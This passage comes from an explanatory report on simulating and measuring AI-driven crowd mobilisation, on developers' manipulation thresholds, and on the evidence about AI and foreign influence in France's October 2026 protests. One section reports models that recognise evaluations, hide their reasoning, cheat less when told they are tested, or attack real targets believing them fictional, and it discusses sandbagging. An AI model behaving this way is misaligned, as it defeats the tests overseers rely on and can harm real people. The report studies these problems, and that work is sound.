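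In the simulation, as on Facebook, the message that mentioned other people worked much better than the slogan alone. But the simulation exaggerated the direct effect of the message with names, which raised turnout by 3.9 percentage points, ten times the 0.39 points on Facebook. It also greatly understated the relative importance of friends. Influence between agents added another 1.7 points, or about 0.4 indirect votes for each direct one, compared with 4.7 on Facebook. A developer who relied on the simulation to study crowds would worry too much about mass messaging and too little about messages between people who know each other.

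Shirani and Bayati give some plausible reasons for the errors. Their agents saw the messages over 30 days, while Facebook users saw theirs on a single day. The agents also had nothing else competing for their attention and never met anyone in person. But nobody has shown that correcting these differences would produce the right numbers.

They also conclude that the agents' stated intentions reliably predicted whether they voted. The set-up largely guarantees this, because the election-day prompt included each agent's latest stated likelihood of voting and an instruction to consider it when answering. The Hong Kong students who planned to march received no such reminder, and most stayed at home. GPT-4.1's training text probably included accounts of the well-known Facebook experiment, so getting the direction of the effect right is weak evidence that a simulation could predict a new event.

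### The PIMMUR critique

Problems of this kind are common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another and not just to totals supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they retain and update what they have learned.
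- **Minimal control:** the instructions don't dictate the result.
- **Unawareness:** the agents don't know what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about real people.

Only 14 of the simulations met all six requirements, and 91.1% broke at least one. Studies of conformity, which are among the most relevant to crowds, did especially badly. Only about 16% of those with enough information to judge hid their purpose from the models, and 18% used real human data for comparison. When the auditors gave six recent models only the agents' instructions, the models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot, so more capable models may be worse at simulating people who have never heard of the experiment.

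The auditors also repeated five studies with altered designs. In one, the original researchers had told a model how many others chose each answer to a question, then checked whether the model changed its own answer. The auditors instead had the model learn the others' views from a group discussion. The odds that the model changed its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original version. In another study, about 56% of agents came to believe a false news story when instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, compared with 33% without that instruction.

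These results show that small choices by the researcher can produce much of the apparent social behaviour, but not that the altered versions are closer to human behaviour. People do conform, and Facebook's reminder told users how many others had voted, so removing such counts could make a simulation less accurate. A model may also be able to identify an experiment's purpose when asked without this affecting its behaviour in the experiment.

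The voting simulation does well on two of the same requirements, varied agents and comparison with a real result. It does less well on control, since its agents were instructed to respond more to posts from accounts they followed. Simulations like this one may help researchers choose which invitations to try in a real park, but they can't establish that a model is safe to release.

### Models that recognise a test

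A model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. A model may therefore have noticed a test even if it writes nothing about it.

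This weakens refusal tests in particular. Suppose a model refuses to help organise an attack 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 5% of real conversations, its refusal rates are

in tests: 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.60 ≈ 94%

in real use: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 62%.

Only the 96% figure comes from a real model, and it concerns alignment tests rather than requests to organise anything. The example illustrates how large the gap could be and is not an estimate of its actual size.

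A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

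The available evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which one added line told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of attempts in which it cheated by taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's would seriously distort a propensity test.

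OpenAI researchers found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. What a model thinks a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it notices the test.

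The hacking incident supports this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated it in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its real targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An AI organiser could likewise wrongly conclude that the people on its contact list were part of a test. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves more caution, since it might disappear outside the test.

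Trials that count people at a harmless event, such as a litter-pick, are less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because a model has no obvious reason to organise the event badly. It might still hold back if it guessed that the researchers were measuring a dangerous ability. They could check for this by giving different runs of the same model different explanations of the exercise and comparing the turnouts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

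### What developers and the EU now require

The main developers and the European Union treat manipulation quite differently, and none of them has a separate threshold for gathering crowds.

| Policy | What it covers | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | An exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | A model that reaches it needs safeguards and a written safety case |
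| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation as one of four named risks | Signatories assess the risk against criteria they set themselves |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No tracked category for persuasion | The framework requires no persuasion test |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Influence campaigns, as part of the safety of agents | Anthropic reports on them separately from its scaling policy's tests |

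Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit threshold. A model reaches it if, through interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" to the point where one could reasonably expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. In November 2025, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither this threshold nor the lower alert level that would prompt a closer look.

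Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. DeepMind set one for biological and similar weapons and another for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that could help cause a bad local riot, but not a national disaster, might therefore fall below every threshold in the framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework gives outsiders little role. It does not specify when outside experts will take part or who can block a release.

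The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names, including risks to public safety, so a developer could assess crowd coordination as a separate risk. It does not specify how many people or how much uplift would make a model unacceptable.

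OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI chose to handle through rules on political campaigning and lobbying and through investigations of misuse, like the one that uncovered the Russian research centre. The new framework tracks only categories that could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few riots come close to that, so dropping persuasion is consistent with the threshold. However, an investigation begins only after people have used the model. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, which still obliges it to assess harmful manipulation, and the GovAI review notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate frameworks for such legal duties.

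Anthropic's counterpart to these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left out persuasion in 2024 because the company thought it was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic has since broadened its practice. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety report reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on malicious influence campaigns in its chapter on agents. That placement is sensible because running a campaign involves many tasks besides conversation. But testing whether a model will assist a campaign or carry one out wouldn't show whether people would turn up in response.

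### Would these thresholds catch a crowd?

King describes DeepMind's threshold as concerning "direct human-AI interactions". Several ways of gathering a crowd would fit that description poorly. A model that raised participation by half a percentage point would not substantially change most people's behaviour, even if those few recruits were enough to make a stalled crowd grow again. An agent that told existing sympathisers where to meet would not change their beliefs. The 30 drivers who blocked a warehouse were responding to ordinary job offers. Members of a group chat might follow fake participants without ever interacting with them directly.

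Read generously, DeepMind's wording could cover many of these cases. It does not limit the number of interactions, and its "high stakes contexts" could include mass action if the company chose to identify it as one. The framework also lists tool use and a model's ability to act on its own among the factors for assessors to consider. The published trial could not cover these cases, because it measured conversations between one person and one chatbot.

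DeepMind recommends relatively modest security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That assumption is reasonable for a gradual change in public opinion, but not for a crowd event such as a bank run, which can do its damage in a day.

A threshold for coordination could instead use the number of people who turn up. A developer might investigate further if novices using its model could, within a week, draw as large a crowd to a park as experienced organisers with paid staff. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and charities, unions and protest groups would have good reasons to want a model that crossed it. Crossing it would therefore be a better reason to monitor the model more closely for misuse than to make it refuse to help people organise.

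## After an event, how could anyone tell whether AI drove it?

Tests before release will miss some dangerous abilities, so investigators will sometimes have to work backwards from a crowd that has already formed. Researchers and governments did this in France in autumn 2026, after a day of mass protest, looting and arson. They had a lot of evidence about public posts but very little about private messages, where an organiser would be harder to see.

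### From an online call to the street

By 11 September, people on social media were calling for demonstrations across France on Saturday 17 October, according to Europeans TODAY's *Will France's Gilets Jaunes return on 17 October?* (2026). They wanted to revive the Yellow Vests, a movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes, and fuel prices were rising again. A week later, Carbonnet (2026) could still ask in *Appel à manifester le 17 octobre* whether there was anything real behind the trend.

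The call drew on an existing movement, Bloquons tout ("Let's block everything"). Conspiracy Watch's *The Manufactured Rage and Conspiracy Theories Behind 'Block Everything' Protests in France* (2025) traces the movement to far-right and conspiracist groups on Telegram and says it then moved sharply to the left.

Secondary school students had meanwhile begun their own protests over conditions in schools. On 1 and 2 October they blockaded several hundred schools, and police arrested nearly 2,000 people on the first day. L'Internaute's *Les Gilets jaunes de retour ?* (2026) reports that some well-known Yellow Vests were sceptical about 17 October until the students mobilised. In Granovetter's model, people with fairly high thresholds would behave this way, though these Yellow Vests may have found the students' cause persuasive. By 16 October activists had planned more than 750 actions, according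 to Réseau Bastille's *Mobilisation du 17 octobre* (2026).

The interior ministry counted 550,000 protesters on 17 October, and the organisers counted 800,000. Yaktu's *Le 17 octobre, entre 550 000 et 800 000 personnes ont manifesté* (2026) describes peaceful gatherings in towns such as Cahors and Tulle, and looting in Marseille and Lille. In Limoges, a group broke into the town hall, and a fire largely destroyed it. That evening, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced 1,200 arrests and accused ultra-left groups of organising violence in several cities.

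The online call came first and set the protest's date. It is much less clear how many people came because of it, since students, trade unionists and former Yellow Vests all had their own networks. Eight days before the protest, Dekens (2026) argued in *From TikTok to the Streets?* that shared locations and logistics matter more than hashtags.

### What 964,000 videos can show

*Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil, 2026) examines 964,000 public videos about the protests, posted from France between 1 September and 29 October. The videos had 16 billion views and 4.5 million comments. The paper tests three arguments for suspending TikTok: that people used the app to coordinate the violence, that images spread the violence, and that AI or foreign operations artificially amplified it.

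Before 17 October, videos that gave a place or time to gather drew 7.5 million views, while explicit calls for violence drew about 100,000. At one participant per thousand views, roughly the rate for the Russian-run event in Houston, the gathering instructions would have brought 7,500 people and the calls for violence 100. Those 7,500 people would be under 2% of the turnout, which suggests that most marchers learned where to go in some other way. One hundred people is few compared with the 1,200 arrests, but they could still do serious damage to a town hall. The Houston rate is only a rough guide, and one person may account for several views.

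| What the researchers measured | What they found | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit calls for violence | About 100,000 views before 17 October | Coded calls, and calls that people posted on the day |
| Places named in advance | Users named the sites of the violence no more than other places | Targets that people chose privately or on the spot |
| Comments pointing to private messaging | About 0.03% of comments | Everything people wrote in the private groups |
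| Identical messages posted at the same time | Rare | One message in many different wordings |
| Videos with an AI label | Under 3% of views | Unlabelled AI videos, and AI that helped with scripts or planning |
| Views of violent videos, compared with the same account's other videos | 34% fewer for small creators, 40% more for the media | What appeared in each person's own feed |

Small shares of such large totals can still be large numbers. For example, 0.03% of the comments is about 1,350, and a single link could bring hundreds of people into a private group. Explicit calls for violence made up 0.27% of comments, or about 12,000. AI-labelled videos may have had up to 480 million views. The low shares are good evidence that most people did not use TikTok for violence, but weak evidence that no small group used it to plan an attack.

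Counting only the calls before 17 October also leaves out the hours when many rioters probably decided to join in. On any day, videos calling for violence received at most 0.11% of views. Videos posted on 17 October received 2.2 billion views, so the calls among them could have received up to 2.4 million. Many of those views would have come after the violence ended.

Images of violence accounted for 14% of all views, compared with 32% for the protesters' demands and 31% for humour. The media posted 1.6% of the videos but received 56% of the views of violence. Among the comments under violent videos, 20.6% condemned the violence and 2.2% celebrated it. This suggests that most viewers who expressed an opinion disapproved, but comments are weak evidence about the few who might riot, because someone could see police losing control in a news clip and decide to go without ever commenting.

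The figures for small creators suggest that TikTok's recommendation system did not generally favour violence, but these are averages, and a few thousand people could still have had feeds containing little else. The researchers also used generative AI to analyse the videos and comments, according to CEPREMAP's full note, *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), which may have introduced errors. If the models missed half the calls for violence, perhaps because people used slang, the true number of views would be nearer 200,000.

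The researchers have asked users to donate their viewing histories so they can see what appeared in personal feeds. Only adults can take part, but minors accounted for 6,773 of the 7,950 police detentions in the school protests up to 13 October. The donations may be more useful for studying 17 October itself, since the interior minister said that most people arrested that day were adults, although anyone who set fire to a building has good reason not to volunteer.

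Two days after the protest, Lecornu had called social networks the rioters' rallying point. Reflets.info's *Surprise : les politiques avaient tout faux à propos de la jeunesse* (2026) took the study as proof that politicians had been completely wrong. The researchers are more careful and do not rule out coordination in private messages. Their results leave Lecornu without public evidence for his claim but do not refute it.

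### Exploiting a protest and causing one

A covert Russian network called Operation Overload tried to exploit the unrest by spreading videos under the names of Western news organisations, according to a restricted European Union assessment covering 7 to 21 October. Some videos falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. But the EU analysts found no evidence that Russia or anyone else had instigated or escalated the protests, and called the activity "the opportunistic exploitation of unrest", according to The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026).

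The French foreign ministry counted views on X from 16 to 18 October. The ten most-viewed posts about the unrest from pro-Russian accounts had 2.8 million views, compared with more than 49 million for the top ten from accounts linked to the American MAGA movement and more than 35 million for the top ten from Israeli officials, media and influencers. Most of these accounts were not covert, and foreigners are free to comment on French news. The counts also don't separate viewers in France from viewers elsewhere.

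The language of a post can suggest who read it. Alliance4Europe, an organisation that campaigns against disinformation, examined posts about the unrest from 11 to 18 October. About 3% of the posts in French blamed migrants or Islam, compared with nearly 19% of those in English (Saillofest, 2026, *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations*). The claim that immigration had thrown the country into chaos therefore seems to have circulated mostly among people who could not have joined a march in Lyon.

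Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026) identifies several known Russian operations, including Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload. In the preface, the disinformation researcher David Colon writes that Matryoshka turned most of its output to the French protests after 17 October. On the following Monday it circulated ten false stories, each under the name of a different news organisation. Colon is certain that the Kremlin interfered in the debate, but he describes the protests as French in origin, centred on French demands and not organised from abroad.

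These findings are consistent because foreign accounts can exploit a protest without causing it. They caused it only if it wouldn't have happened without them. A video from 19 October can't have brought anyone to a protest on the 17th, but it could have influenced later protests, so investigators need to examine each date separately.

The evidence against foreign instigation is fairly strong but incomplete for the first weeks. The EU assessment starts on 7 October and Alliance4Europe's data on 11 October, both several weeks after the first calls. The TikTok study covers early September, and none of its six indicators revealed a large foreign operation, but it includes only videos posted from France on one platform. Someone abroad could have planted an early call on Telegram or Facebook without appearing in any of the three sources. Even then, the planted call would not explain why students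 and Yellow Vests later decided to join.

This work also does not show that an AI system organised the protest or the looting. Many people now use chatbots for ordinary work, and the organisers may well have used them to write leaflets, but public videos would not reveal that.

### Measuring the effect on those who came

To determine whether AI drove an event, an investigator needs evidence that AI-made material reached the participants before they decided to go. That requires a record of when each post appeared and when each person saw it. Total view counts don't provide this, because they combine views from participants, opponents and people who saw the posts the following week.

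Suppose investigators in an invented town obtain the viewing histories of 200 rioters and of 200 similar residents who stayed at home. Before the riot, 80 of the rioters had seen AI-made calls to take part, compared with 40 of the others. The odds ratio, which compares exposure in the two groups, is

(80 ÷ 120) ÷ (40 ÷ 160) ≈ 2.67.

If the calls caused the whole difference, and rioters were a small part of the town, the share of rioters who would not have come without them is about

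0.40 × (2.67 − 1) ÷ 2.67 ≈ 0.25,

or 50 of the 200. The true number could be lower, because people who already wanted to riot would be more likely to look for such calls or to have an algorithm recommend them. It could also be higher if some of the 50 brought friends who had never seen the calls.

A comparison case can help separate these explanations if something unrelated to people's anger changed what they saw. The Facebook outages in Germany came close to meeting this condition. A deliberate block would usually be less informative. *Après les pillages du 17 octobre, faut-il couper les réseaux sociaux ?* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reports that after 17 October the former prime minister Gabriel Attal proposed temporarily blocking platforms in the areas affected by violence. The authorities would have chosen towns for their recent violence, so the blocked towns would already have been more violent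 than the rest.

An earlier protest is another possible comparison. Euronews' *Who's behind calls for a 10 September nationwide shutdown in France?* (2025) describes how the call for it also began in fringe online groups before mainstream politicians took it up. Comparing 10 September with 17 October could show what the student movement added, but it could not isolate AI's effect, because fuel prices, the political situation and the available AI systems had all changed in between.

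AI developers and platforms each hold part of the remaining evidence. A developer's logs can show that an account asked for 500 versions of a call to riot, or ran an agent that wrote to strangers, and when. A platform's records can show who controlled the accounts that posted the calls and whose feeds the posts reached. An investigator would have to match a text in the developer's logs to a post on the platform, then match that post to people who saw it and later turned up. If the platform's records showed that only three participants had seen any of the 500 versions, AI was involved but probably made little difference.

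Finding no logs would prove less than finding them, because someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, and companies may delete old records before anybody asks for them. Investigators would therefore need to ask companies within days to preserve their records. They should also keep their requests narrow, because the organisers of a lawful march may use the same chatbot. Researchers outside the companies have much less access, and CEPREMAP calls for platforms to share more data with them, as EU law provides.

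### Accounts that behave too much alike

Investigators usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for similarities that separate people would be unlikely to share. Suppose two accounts each post 20 links in a month, from a pool of 1,000 equally popular ones. If they chose independently, the expected number in common would be

20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4.

If two accounts have shared 12 of the same links, and usually post them within a minute of each other, coincidence is a poor explanation. Investigators can compare every pair of accounts this way, connect the pairs that are unusually similar and look for clusters. Some links are more popular than others, so sharing an obscure one should count for more than sharing the day's main headline. Timing can also connect activity on different sites, as it did in the study of 4chan raids.

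Technical evidence can support the behavioural evidence. *Rokh Solis*, a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes a campaign aimed at the March 2026 municipal elections. Four of the campaign's websites shared technical features, and accounts with several signs of being fake promoted them on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook. Platforms can go further by checking whether supposedly separate people use the same devices, phone numbers or internet connections.

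AI makes the wording of posts a much weaker clue that accounts are coordinated. A person running 100 fake accounts once had to write 100 messages or copy the same one, and copying made the accounts easy to find. In an AI swarm, each account can word the message differently. The French researchers' search for identical messages would probably have caught accounts copying one message but missed a swarm.

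Behaviour is harder to disguise than wording. In the simulated propaganda campaign described earlier, the AI operators mostly re-shared one another, which investigators could notice however the posts were worded. To fake a consensus, a swarm also has to make several accounts support the same thing where the same readers will see them. Accounts that never overlap are difficult to detect, but less likely to look like a crowd.

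Unfortunately, real protesters overlap too. Half a million people who support the same march will repeat its date, share its map and perhaps post a slogan together at six o'clock. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss a protest and 500 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine accounts would flag

0.90 × 500 = 450 fake accounts

0.01 × 99,500 = 995 genuine accounts.

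More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. A government that published 1,445 as its count of bots would be reporting nearly three times the true number. The detector is still useful for choosing which accounts to examine by hand.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

Finding a network of accounts does not show whether anyone noticed it. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, proposed the Breakout Scale to compare how far such operations spread beyond the accounts that started them.

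| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

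The scale is useful soon after an operation is discovered because investigators can often observe these steps without knowing what anyone believed or did. It helps them avoid treating 10,000 posts that nobody read as a major threat. OpenAI's Category 5 rating for the Russian research centre therefore means prominent people had spread its material.

The scale is more useful for deciding what to investigate first than for determining what caused a riot, because a high category is not evidence that the operation caused a crowd. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026) reports that on 21 October President Emmanuel Macron denounced AI-generated images of the French protests and directly criticised Donald Trump. If a president repeated a fake made by an influence operation, the operation would reach Category 5, even if the fake first appeared after everyone had gone home. Category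 6 includes both calls for violence that are ignored and campaigns that bring thousands of people into the street.

### The cost of a wrong answer

France nearly suspended TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat on the theory that social media had driven the violence. CNRS's *TikTok a-t-il vraiment attisé les violences ?* (2026) reports that on 22 October Lecornu asked telecommunications companies to prepare for a temporary suspension. The government considered imposing it on 24 October but never did. Such a block is technically possible, but French and European law restrict it tightly, according to RTL's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour empêcher les violences* (2026).

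A suspension might have prevented some violence if rioters were relying on these apps and could not easily switch to others. It would also have cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. In the TikTok study, 86% of the views were of videos that showed no violence. Before 17 October, gathering instructions had drawn 75 times as many views as calls for violence. Those instructions are part of preparing an assembly, which international law protects.

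Narrower measures carry less risk. RTL's *"Une pratique de régime autoritaire" ?* (2026) describes a Senate amendment to speed up the removal of content that calls for violence. Such a rule would leave most protest videos alone if platforms applied it accurately, but the pressure to act quickly could lead them to delete lawful posts. *« Fais attention à ce que tu publies »* (Boero, 2026) reports that TikTok began warning French users to be careful when they published a video. Meanwhile, Intelligence Online's *Sahar, les grandes oreilles du renseignement intérieur pour surveiller TikTok* (2026) reports that two police intelligence services were using a private company's tools to monitor the platform. Monitoring can warn police of an attack, but people who expect to be monitored may avoid discussing even a peaceful march.

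A government could also use real evidence of fake accounts to dismiss a real protest. European Civic Forum's *Civic Space Report 2026* (2026) already finds restrictions on protest rights and "foreign agents" rhetoric spreading across Europe. Macron avoided this mistake in October, when he said there was foreign manipulation of information but no visible foreign interference behind the protests. Others could easily blur the distinction. For example, Bloquons tout began in conspiracist Telegram groups, but that tells us little about why a student marched a year later. In one survey cited by CEPREMAP, 92% of people aged 16 to 20 thought the school students' demands were justified.

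Missing a real operation is also dangerous, because whoever ran it could try again with a larger budget. Waiting for complete proof can leave the public with rumours, as it did after the Southport killings. Investigators can reduce both problems if they publish early what they know about who posted what and say that they have not yet measured the posts' effect.

The amount of proof needed should depend on the response. A platform can remove forged news videos because they are forged, even if nobody acted on them. Suspending a whole network would require good evidence that people were using it to organise serious violence and that a narrower measure would not work. A government that wanted to dismiss the demands of more than half a million people as artificial would have to show that most of them would have stayed at home without the deception. Nobody has produced such evidence for France.
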